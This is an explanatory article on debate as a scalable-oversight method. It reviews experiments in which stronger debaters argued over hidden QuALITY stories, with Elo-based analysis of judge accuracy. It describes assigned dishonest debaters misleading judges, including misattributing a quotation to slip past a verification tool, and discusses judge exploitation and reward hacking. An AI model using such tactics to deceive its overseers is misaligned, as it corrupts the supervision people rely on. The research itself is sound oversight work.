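# Does stronger debating help the honest side? Experiments on debater optimisation and inference compute

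## The claim that honest argument is easier to defend, and how experiments test it

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two language models argue against each other, and a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do decides which is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can give accurate feedback to systems more capable than themselves.

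Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game for training AI systems. Two players receive a question and each states an answer; the answers may be the same. The players then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each player to win more often. Both players can be copies of one model, a method called self-play that had already produced superhuman Go programs. After training, the system can give its opening answer without holding a debate.

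Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has a small factual question to settle and can ignore the many other differences between Alaska and Bali. The rules favour the attacker because one exposed flaw is enough to defeat a case, however many other points it contains. A player arguing for a falsehood therefore has to defend every part of it against an opponent who only has to find the weakest.

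The proposal therefore rests on the conjecture that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. They hoped that, if it does, both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), and self-play will get close to such an equilibrium. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web summary of the paper, Amodei and Irving conceded that they had no theoretical guarantee that self-play would get close.

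The theory behind the conjecture assumes optimal debaters. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, two optimal debaters enable it to decide every problem in PSPACE. This class includes perfect play in turn-limited Go, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger than the class of problems the judge could decide alone. But optimal play may need enormous computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the 2018 framework assumes an honest player able to simulate AI systems for exponentially many steps, and they designed protocols in which polynomially many are enough.

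Real debaters have limited resources, so they may fail to find the flaw in a long false argument. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Irving and colleagues also wanted the two players evenly matched, because a much stronger player might lie in ways that the weaker one could not refute. Self-play keeps the players matched, but as both get stronger, the honest side finds better refutations and the dishonest side finds better lies, and the rules don't determine which side gains more.

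### Setting up the contest

In the 2018 game, neither player has to lie. Experimenters usually force one to, as in the 2018 paper's own small experiment with images, because they want to see whether honesty wins. Most work with language models before 2026 therefore used assigned-answer debate, in which the experimenter takes a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and gives each debater one of them to defend. The "honest side" is then the debater with the correct answer, whatever that model would have said if asked. A model that argues for a wrong answer it sincerely believes still counts as the dishonest side.

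The judge must also be at a disadvantage, and experimenters arrange this in two ways. The first is an information gap. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see and had them quote from it as evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, added a tool that marks quotations as verified if they appear in the story. They observed that without this tool, the dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

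With a reasoning gap, by contrast, everyone sees the same question, but the debaters are more capable models than the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used mathematics, logic and science questions to study this gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A reasoning gap is closer to the situation for which Irving and colleagues (2018) designed debate, but it is harder to arrange, since a fairly capable judge may already know the answer and a very weak one may not follow the arguments. Irving and colleagues had proposed the information gap, in which debaters know more than the judge rather than reason better, as a substitute because machines in 2018 mostly did not reason better than people.

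Debate accuracy means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone. When a text is hidden from the judge, the judge's accuracy with access to that text gives a rough upper bound. Michael and colleagues introduced another comparison, consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard practice of training a model on people's approval of its answers, in which no opponent challenges the model.

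Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants argue for a falsehood and nobody contradicts them. A debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge worse off than with no help.

The 2018 proposal had the judge vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues relaxed that rule, and the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments also weigh the whole transcript. A debater whose lie has been refuted can therefore still win if the rest of the case is persuasive enough. This affects how far the experiments bear on the conjecture, because they measure whether the judge sides with the honest debater on balance.

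### Ways of making a debater stronger

The simplest way to strengthen a debater is to use a better base model. But that changes many things at once, including how willing the model is to argue for something false, so researchers also strengthen a fixed model.

Best-of-N sampling does this without altering the model. The debater writes N arguments, a scoring model or the judge rates how persuasive each one is, and the debater submits the top one. Suppose a debater has a pool of four possible arguments with scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Picking one at random gives an average score of 0.55. Under best-of-2 the debater draws two at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the higher. The best argument then comes up with probability 7/16, the next with 5/16, then 3/16 and 1/16, and the average score rises to 0.65. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.73. In general, with K arguments ranked from 1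 (worst) to K (best) and n draws, the argument of rank r gets chosen with probability

(r/K)^n − ((r−1)/K)^n.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. The research group Arcadia Alignment used this calculation in 2026 to vary n without generating new arguments each time.

The procedure does not check whether an argument is true, so it strengthens the case for the incorrect answer as well as the correct one. That makes it useful here, and some researchers treat it as a low-compute stand-in for training. Khan and colleagues took the scores from a language model that, like the judge, had not read the story, whereas Kenton and colleagues in 2024 had the debater model itself pick the most persuasive of four arguments. The more closely the scorer resembles the judge, the more the selection will favour arguments that exploit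 the judge's particular weaknesses, along with good arguments. Winning through those weaknesses is called judge exploitation, or judge hacking.

Khan and colleagues also tried critique and refinement. Another model writes several criticisms of a draft argument, the scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to rewrite the draft.

Experimenters can also use more computation by having debaters write more, either in extra rounds of argument or in thinking tokens, the private reasoning that a model writes before it speaks and that the judge does not see. Both give a debater more time, but only extra rounds let each side answer the other. To separate these effects, Arcadia Alignment compared debates with a model that had no opponent but could think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained.

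Last, researchers can train the debaters on their wins, as the 2018 proposal intended. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) did this on the hidden-text task in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did it on mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using full reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training can go further than best-of-N sampling, which only picks among things the model would already say now and then. Many small updates can lead to arguments that the original model would almost never have produced, and these may be sounder or just better at tricking the judge.

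### From Elo ratings to judge accuracy

To compare debaters of different strengths, Khan and colleagues let them argue against one another (cross-play) and fitted Elo ratings to the results, as chess federations do for players. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

A debater's overall rating measures its persuasiveness, averaged over the sides it has to defend, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Researchers who do know the answers can treat each debater as two players, one with rating C that defends correct answers and one with rating I that defends incorrect ones. The difference A = C − I is the correct-side advantage.

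Now let the debater argue against a copy of itself. The honest copy has rating C and the dishonest copy has rating I, and the judge is right exactly when the honest copy wins. Substituting into the formula gives

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)).

Accuracy depends only on the difference between the honest and dishonest sides' ratings. It is 50% when the honest side has no advantage, 64% with an advantage of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400.

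A debater can become far more persuasive without changing the judge's accuracy. If one debater is rated 1050 on the correct side and 950 on the incorrect side, and a stronger one is rated 1350 and 1250, the stronger debater beats the weaker one 91% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 76% of the time when arguing for the incorrect one. But both debaters are rated 100 points higher on the correct side, so when either debates itself, the judge picks the correct answer 64% of the time. For debate to work better as models improve, the rating on the correct side has to rise faster than the rating on the incorrect side.

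The equation is exact only if the Elo model fits, which it can fail to do, for example, when the advantage varies between questions. If the advantage is 0 points on half of the questions and 400 on the other half, the average of 200 predicts 76% accuracy, but the judge's true accuracy is about 70%. Khan and colleagues therefore measured self-play accuracy directly, on separate questions from those used for the ratings.

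### Level and slope

Two different findings can support the honest side. The first is that it is ahead at a given budget, which holds if both debaters are the same model with the same budget and the judge picks the correct one of two answers more than half of the time. The second is that its lead widens as both debaters get stronger, which holds if the judge's accuracy rises. The honest side can be ahead even while its lead is shrinking. If its advantage drops from 200 Elo points to 100 as models improve, accuracy falls from 76% to 64%, and testing only the weaker models would not reveal the decline.

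An advantage for the correct side is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge may already know the answer. If a judge ignores the debaters and answers from memory, correctly 76% of the time, the ratings will show a 200-point advantage for the correct side even though the arguments had no effect. This is much less of a worry when the questions are about a text the judge cannot see than when they are about general knowledge. It is why the judge's accuracy with debate has to be compared with the judge's accuracy alone, as well as with 50%. Commercial models have also been trained to be honest. Both Khan and colleagues and, in 2024, Kenton and colleagues warned that their debaters might argue less well for falsehoods for this reason, in which case part of the measured advantage comes from that training and would vanish with a debater that hadn't had it.

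The first worry applies less to the slope, since the judge's memory stays the same while the debaters change. The second still applies, because a stronger base model may also lie more or less readily. Comparisons within a single model, such as between best-of-1 and best-of-16, reduce this problem. It also helps to measure the slope in Elo points where possible, because accuracy flattens near the top. Going from 0 to 100 Elo points adds 14 percentage points of accuracy, while going from 300 to 400 adds only 6.

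### When one side proposes and the other criticises

Most of the experiments from 2026 use a different format, proposer–critic debate, in which one model writes a solution to an open problem and the other argues that it is wrong. Some versions then allow the proposer a rebuttal. The judge accepts or rejects the solution. Neither model is assigned a correct answer, so which side is honest depends on what the proposer wrote. The critic is the honest side if the solution is wrong and the dishonest side if it attacks a correct one, which a zero-sum game gives it an incentive to do.

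This makes 50% accuracy an unreliable baseline. If 80% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time without detecting any errors. It is therefore necessary to measure separately how often the judge accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones, or to use a measure that combines the two. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero when a judge's verdicts are unrelated to correctness.

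It also adds a second measure, proposer accuracy, which is the share of solutions that are correct, whatever the judge decides. Assigned-answer debates have no equivalent because the experimenter picks the answers. Proposer accuracy is arguably the measure that matters for training, since the system in use will answer without a debate. Arcadia Alignment used it as the final measure for this reason, and Michael said in a talk that a main gap in the earlier evidence was whether a more accurate supervisor leads to a more accurate model.

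The proposer's accuracy and the judge's accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose that before training, 60% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80%. After training, 85% of solutions are correct, but the critic is now so forceful that the judge accepts only half of the correct ones, while rejecting 90% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy has fallen to 56%. The proposer can still improve under this judge, because reinforcement learning compares attempts, and the judge is still five times as likely to accept a correct attempt as a wrong one.

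The reverse can also happen, and is worse. Suppose a proposer has ten solutions to a problem, five of them correct. The judge accepts all five and rejects four of the wrong ones, but gives its highest score to the fifth wrong one, which is very well presented. The judge is 90% accurate on these ten solutions, but a proposer that submits the highest-scoring one is never right, while one that picks at random is right half the time.

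## Best-of-N debaters arguing over a hidden text (Khan et al., 2024)

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not. When the researchers made the debaters stronger, mainly by best-of-N sampling, the judge became more accurate on this task.

### The reading task

The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues used its science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. To get hard questions with clear answers, they kept only those that every annotator with unlimited reading time answered correctly but fewer than half of the annotators limited to 45 seconds did. Each question has four answer options, and the debates used the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had rated the best distractor.

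One question was about the part a girl called Teena plays in two chapters of a story. Both answers describe her as Eddie's friend and neighbour, who goes on a hike with him. In the correct answer, they look for radioactivity, find none and have lunch, while in the incorrect one he teaches her about isotopes on the way. Eddie does explain isotopes in the story, so the dishonest debater could quote him. The honest debater replied by quoting Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is, and pointed out that this conversation takes place at dinner, after the hike. A human judge picked the correct answer with 85% confidence.

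Each debate had three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote simultaneously, having seen only the earlier rounds. The researchers asked for 100 words per argument and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, because model judges favour longer arguments even when they are worse. They gave both debaters nearly identical instructions, without telling them whether their answer was correct.

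Debaters put their quotations in tags, and a program checked whether the exact words appeared in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge was told to trust only quotations that passed. The program didn't check who was speaking or when. In a debate about what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier, the dishonest debater attributed one of the narrator's lines to Paul, and the quotation passed because the words were in the story. The honest debater objected but kept repeating a single quotation of its own and never quoted the lines that would have shown who was speaking. The judge picked the wrong answer, though with only 55% confidence.

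For best-of-N, GPT-4-Turbo, which had not seen the story either, scored each candidate argument. It read the debate so far with the candidate added, and the score was the log probability it gave to the debater's answer being correct. The opponent's argument for that round did not exist yet, so the researchers put in a fixed sentence claiming that the other answer was better. The selection therefore favoured arguments that were persuasive before anyone had replied to them. Scores could be very close, as in one published example where two candidates received log probabilities of about −0.0002 and −0.048 (probabilities of 99.98% and 95%).

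### The tournament

The researchers entered 20 debaters in a tournament. Each was one of four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) with some amount of best-of-N sampling, critique and refinement, or both. The tournament used a Swiss system, in which each debater meets opponents with similar records, and stopped after four rounds and 40 matches. A full round-robin would have taken 190. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time. GPT-4-Turbo judged every transcript twice, with the order of the debaters reversed the second time, because model judges tend to favour one position.

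The researchers then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates, with Claude 2.1 at best-of-1 fixed at zero. To measure judge accuracy, they had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Reusing the same questions could have created a correlation between ratings and accuracy, because quirks of those questions could have affected both.

### Accuracy with the strongest debaters

The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection. Khan and colleagues gave consultants the same selection procedure and twice as many words per argument, so that the judge read as much text as in a debate.

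| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| With the story | 92.5% | about 89% or more |

The figure for humans who had the story is an estimate from QuALITY's original annotators. The model judge scored at chance without help, so it was not answering from memory. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between its score without help and its score with the story.

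A small replication found similar judge accuracy without best-of-N selection. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and N set to 1, at a cost of about $60. The judge was right on 16 questions without help, 33 with debate and 34 with the story. Debate accuracy was 82.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that the original accuracy is reproducible, but the margin is too wide to tell whether accuracy at best-of-1 is above or below the 76% at best-of-16, and Fleming did not vary N. The replication also used the original's code, dataset and type of model, so it doesn't test whether the result holds in other settings.

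### What happened as the debaters got stronger

In the tournament, debaters had higher ratings when defending correct answers than incorrect ones, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Judge accuracy in self-play also rose with overall rating, a correlation Khan and colleagues described as strong. They called this weak evidence that debate produces truthful information under optimal play, and suggested that still stronger debaters would further improve accuracy.

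Khan et al. published each side's ratings and the accuracies at each N as plots rather than tables, but they gave three overall ratings, averaged over three model judges: 141 for GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16, 79 for Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 and −60 for GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16. The 201-point gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo means that GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between the two.

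Drawing more arguments helped weak models most. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16 beat its own best-of-1 version 77% of the time, whereas GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 beat its best-of-4 version only 53% of the time and was level with best-of-8. GPT-4-Turbo did not improve further at best-of-32. The researchers suspected that the higher sampling temperature they used for best-of-32 had made the arguments too varied.

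The base model influenced a debater's rating more than the selection did. The slope across the whole tournament therefore largely reflects the choice of base model, and base models differ in more than persuasiveness. When the researchers plotted each strategy separately, accuracy still rose with the debater's rating. That plot comes closer to comparing debaters that differ only in persuasiveness, although going from best-of-1 to higher N also raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8.

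Accuracy rose with best-of-N, but not with extra rounds, another way to use more computation. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between GPT-4-Turbo debaters at best-of-16. With a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy stayed high but did not rise, and with a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge it fell significantly after the second round. They took this to mean that the dishonest side becomes more persuasive to model judges as a debate goes on. Yet by the scoring model's probabilities, the dishonest side became less persuasive in later rounds. The two findings may be compatible, since the scorer rates an argument before seeing the opponent's reply to it, but the researchers did not reconcile them.

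### Why critique and refinement did less

Critique and refinement made debaters more persuasive, but less so than best-of-N did. Drawing four arguments, writing eight critiques of the best one and then drawing four rewrites takes 16 model calls, the same as best-of-16, but produced a weaker debater. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, a version that chose among 16 critiques won only 50.4% of its debates against a version that submitted its first draft.

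Khan and colleagues concluded that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. The procedure may also contribute, because best-of-N keeps an argument only if the scorer rates it above the alternatives, whereas critique and refinement replaces the draft without checking that the rewrite is more persuasive. The critic could also misquote the story, or ask the dishonest debater for evidence that the story didn't contain. Debaters conceded more often after receiving such criticism, and the researchers had to revise the instructions many times to reduce this.

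Part of best-of-N's lead came from the choice of judge. GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the tournament, so best-of-N was selecting for that judge's preferences. In a match between Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques, the best-of-4 version won 57% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts, the version with critiques won 52% of the time.

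### The opposite slope in consultancy

When Khan and colleagues applied the same methods to consultants, judge accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Selection helped consultants with incorrect answers more than those with correct ones. The researchers' explanation is that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for incorrect ones. In their view, this left the incorrect side more room to improve, because sampling could find deceptive approaches that the model would not usually take.

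Some of the decline follows from how consultancy works. Let p be the probability that the judge agrees with a consultant who has the correct answer, and q the probability that the judge agrees with one who has the incorrect answer. Since each kind of consultant appears half the time, the consultant's win rate is

W = (p + q)/2,

and the judge's accuracy is

(p + 1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + p − W.

Once p is close to 1, a consultant can only win more often by winning more with incorrect answers, so each percentage point added to the win rate lowers the judge's accuracy by one percentage point. In Fleming's replication, the judge agreed with 39 of the 40 consultants who had the correct answer and 27 of the 40 who had the incorrect one, so p was already 97.5% without any selection. The judge's accuracy was 65%, or 52 correct verdicts out of 80. (Fleming's table gives 57.5% for average consultancy, which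 doesn't match its counts.) A consultant who always wins leaves the judge with exactly 50% accuracy, and Khan and colleagues added this point to their data when fitting the downward line.

In self-play debate, by contrast, accuracy can move in either direction, because one copy's win is the other's loss and the win rate always averages 50%. The rise in debate accuracy is therefore more informative than the fall in consultancy accuracy.

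The contrast between debate and consultancy is still evidence about the opponent's role. The 16 candidate arguments for an incorrect answer varied much more in score than those for a correct answer, so choosing the best should help the dishonest side more, as it did in consultancy. In debate the honest side gained more, even though the scorer chose the arguments in the same way. The most likely reason is that an opponent who has read the story can rebut the argument selected for a false answer. The opponent also has every reason to supply key evidence that a dishonest consultant would hide. Human judges' failure to draw out such hidden evidence caused 74% of their errors in consultancy.

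### Weaker judges and different scorers

Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also judged the debates, although neither had helped to select the arguments. Both became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, as GPT-4-Turbo had, so the improvement was not limited to the model whose preferences had guided the selection. But GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater strength, and the weaker judges were worse at distinguishing stronger debaters from weaker ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the debater, best-of-16 beat best-of-1 77% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 73% when Claude 2.1 judged and 64% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

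The researchers also replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4-Base as the scorer but kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Accuracy was lower than before and rose less clearly with debater strength. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models favouring different arguments. GPT-4-Base was also a poor scorer, with a strong bias towards one answer position. The debaters' ratings came from the original tournament and may be too high or too low when a different model selects their arguments.

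Accuracy was highest when the scorer was identical to the judge, even though this setup should carry the greatest risk of judge exploitation. So at this strength of selection, choosing better arguments improved accuracy more than any errors the scorer and judge shared reduced it.

However, the researchers measured this upward slope after addressing several of the judge's weaknesses. A word limit kept debaters from becoming more persuasive just by writing more. When the researchers tested arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words, the longer ones got higher ratings. They also reversed the order of the debaters to correct for the judge's bias towards one position, and rewrote the judge's instructions to make it less willing to believe unverified quotations, which it sometimes did even when told not to.

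Having GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. In consultancy, the same technique lowered accuracy by up to half a point. If the judge's mistakes are partly random, repeated votes will remove some of them, but voting can't help when the consultant has withheld evidence the judge needs.

### Human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a training and selection period. They selected judges for agreement with one another and for the quality of their written explanations, without using the correct answers to the hard questions, because debate is meant for situations where nobody has those answers. The final test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements across debate and consultancy. Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy, both when judges only read a finished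 transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the models between rounds (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debate. The 60% accuracy for unaided judges comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain over no help is less exact than the comparison with consultancy.

Human judges were also better than the model judge at knowing when they were right. In finished-transcript debates, discarding human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

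The final test used only GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 as debater, so it can't show how accuracy changes with debater strength. The closest evidence comes from a later batch of 32 questions in which people judged two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 at best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo at best-of-16. Accuracy was lower than in any batch with GPT-4 debaters. This agrees with the model judges' results, but it compares different base models on different questions. The two weaker debaters also did about equally well, although model judges had rated them 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues inferred that people and models find different things persuasive.

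Within the GPT-4 family, there is little sign that best-of-N selection helped human judges. While developing the study, the researchers ran several smaller batches, starting with GPT-4 debaters that had no best-of-N or critique. Accuracy on finished transcripts was between 86% and 92% in every batch, and the 88% for the most heavily optimised debaters is in the lower half of that range. The batches differed in their questions, instructions and word limits, which could have masked a modest gain. But the evidence that best-of-N itself raises accuracy comes from model judges.

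Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the question. A stronger honest debater would find more of these lines, which could improve judges' accuracy. Judges' inattention played a part in 25% of the mistakes, and better debaters might not fix that.

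### One dataset

Readers objected to the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, because it turns the result of one set of experiments into a general rule. People who work on AI policy might read only the title, and it would be bad for them to be wrong about whether persuasiveness improves accuracy. Others thought that a title has no room for qualifications and that the abstract mattered more. The researchers agreed to qualify the abstract. In the conference proceedings version, Khan and colleagues wrote that debate "consistently helps" both kinds of judge, without naming the dataset. A later version limits the claim to QuALITY and adds that the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters.

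That limit matters because debate had failed in the researchers' own earlier trials on other tasks. When GPT-4 debated before a GPT-4 judge that had the same information, debate was less accurate than the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. They then paired GPT-4 debaters with a judge weaker at reasoning, Claude 2. On tasks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the judge did no better with debate than alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and thought the set-up was worth trying again with the next generation of models.

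These trials show that the level depended on the hidden text. They do not show the slope reversing, because none of them varied the debaters' strength. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the rating exercise on more tasks. They found a smaller and less consistent gain in accuracy and doubted how well the result carries over from QuALITY.

### Light optimisation

Some readers expected "more persuasive" to mean a debater trained against the judge, and thought a result from sampling alone would generalise much less. The researchers replied that best-of-N with the judge as scorer approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but accepted that training would apply much more optimisation pressure and produce a wider range of ratings. They said they would not be surprised if debaters who knew their judge was a language model found strange strategies that broke the link between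 persuasiveness and accuracy.

The objection seems right, though limited. Choosing from sixteen samples instead of four barely improved GPT-4-Turbo, and most of the differences in strength that selection produced were smaller than those between base models. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on winning arguments from human debates, which made it more persuasive, but it still lost to Claude 2.0. Showing Claude 2.1 examples of past debates helped very little. So the slope describes debaters from 2023 over a fairly narrow range of strength. Later researchers used reinforcement learning to train debaters on the same reading task and cover a wider range.

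### How much of the work the quotations do

A debater with the correct answer will usually have better quotations to choose from. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by running the debates in three formats, with GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-16 as debater. Accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher in the usual format, where they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The researchers concluded that free argument helps the dishonest side, but kept it because it is more natural to read and closer to how people use language models. Human judges also relied on quotations, and 81% of those surveyed said they mostly decided on that basis.

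This makes the result narrower than a claim about honest argument in general. On this task, much of the honest side's lead comes from a tool that stops the other side from inventing evidence. The same tool may account for part of the slope. Stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more of their quotations passed the check. Best-of-N also increased the number of verified quotations for every base model, as expected, since the scorer is told to trust only those. If both sides quote more accurately, the side the story supports should gain more. But the three-way test used debaters of a single strength, so it can't show whether accuracy would still rise with N without the tool.

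The researchers accepted the limitation and argued that useful forms of debate will need checkable evidence, such as quotations from trusted sources, experimental data or simulations. This is reasonable for many questions, but such evidence is harder to provide when, as they also noted, a model relies on knowledge from its training that it can't easily cite.

### Models that argue badly for falsehoods

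Because of their honesty training, the debaters sometimes conceded when they were assigned the incorrect answer, which led the judge to the correct one. If a model always conceded the incorrect side, the judge would be 100% accurate, but the debates would not show how well a more deceptive debater could mislead the judge. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned their instructions to raise the debaters' win rate rather than the judge's accuracy. They chose plausible wrong answers, since a long story usually contains something to quote in support of one. They also did not tell debaters which side was correct, because a model concedes more when told it is defending a falsehood. Even so, a small rewording of the consultants' instructions once led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions.

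Several readers suggested using debaters without this training. The researchers answered that they had tried GPT-4's base model, which could hardly follow the instructions, and that no AI company was offering a model trained to be helpful but not honest or harmless. Fleming had also planned to avoid the training by using a base version of Llama, Meta's open model, but technical problems prevented it. So the objection still applies to the 76% level.

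This objection is weaker for the trend within a single model than for comparisons between base models. Best-of-N should discard concessions because they are unpersuasive, which helps the dishonest side. If concessions were the main source of the honest side's lead, drawing more arguments should therefore shrink that lead, but accuracy rose.

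## Debaters trained to win on the same reading task (2023–2025)

Khan and colleagues left open whether training the debaters would also make judges more accurate. Two teams trained debaters on the QuALITY stories, in 2023 and 2024, and a third group evolved the debaters' instructions in 2025. Judge accuracy did not clearly rise with debater strength in the 2023 experiment, but it rose by about 4 percentage points in the 2024 one. The 2025 group also reported that accuracy rose with debater strength, though on very few questions.

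### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described the earliest of these experiments. The debaters and the judge were fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, only the debaters could read the story, and a program checked their quotations. Because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, each debater gave a single speech without seeing the other's and could only try to anticipate objections.

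In each training debate, the model wrote one argument for each answer. Each argument's reward was the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gave its answer. If the judge thought answer A was 80% likely, the odds were 4 to 1, so the argument for A earned +1.39 and the argument for B earned −1.39. Meanwhile, Radhakrishnan used supervised learning to train the judge to predict the correct answer from the arguments. Training used 1,586 questions, and testing used 500 others.

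Later checkpoints (saved versions of the model) won more debates than earlier ones, and best-of-N sampling made the debaters stronger still. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all the debaters, was 73.1% before training, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A judge that received the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

But these figures compare judges, so they show the benefit of training the judge. To see the effect of the debaters, Radhakrishnan kept the judge fixed and plotted its accuracy against the debaters' Elo ratings. The ratings had no strong effect on accuracy for any version of the judge. Radhakrishnan thought this more likely reflected the models' limited abilities than a problem with debate.

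A modest gain would also have been hard to detect, because with 500 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. The arguments added little to begin with, raising the untrained judge's accuracy from 67.2% to only 73.1%. By comparison, Khan and colleagues' judge had scored 48% without help.

Accuracy fell sharply when the dishonest debater was stronger. Under the Elo formula, a judge who is 77.7% accurate when a model debates itself gives the correct side an advantage of about 217 points, so a dishonest debater whose overall rating is 217 points higher would bring accuracy down to 50%. Training the judge made it more resistant to such mismatches, though Radhakrishnan still saw clear room for improvement.

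### How Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model that another company had modified to read up to 262,000 tokens. Debates had two turns. Each side first made its case without seeing the other's, then could respond in the second turn.

Arnesen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate existing debates. They used 564 speeches by human debaters from Michael and colleagues' experiments and 2,010 speeches by GPT-4-Turbo at best-of-32 from Khan and colleagues' experiments. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's ability to follow them. They then trained this supervised model by self-play.

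For the self-play stage, the researchers adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In a debate with several turns, the value of an opening speech depends on what follows, so the researchers let each debate branch. One debater wrote two alternative opening speeches, while its opponent wrote one. The debate then continued separately from each opening, and in each branch the same debater wrote two alternative second speeches. This produced four complete transcripts, and the judge stated its confidence in that debater's answer after each. An opening speech's score was the average confidence over the two transcripts that contained it, and a second speech's score was the confidence for its one transcript. Each debate supplied three pairs of speeches. With 1,252 questions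 and each side taking a turn as the branching debater, each iteration produced 7,512 pairs.

Standard DPO records only which speech is better. Arnesen and colleagues also wanted to use how much better it was. If the judge's confidence is c0 after one speech and c1 after the other, they set the target probability of preferring the first to

P = σ(γ(c0 − c1)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

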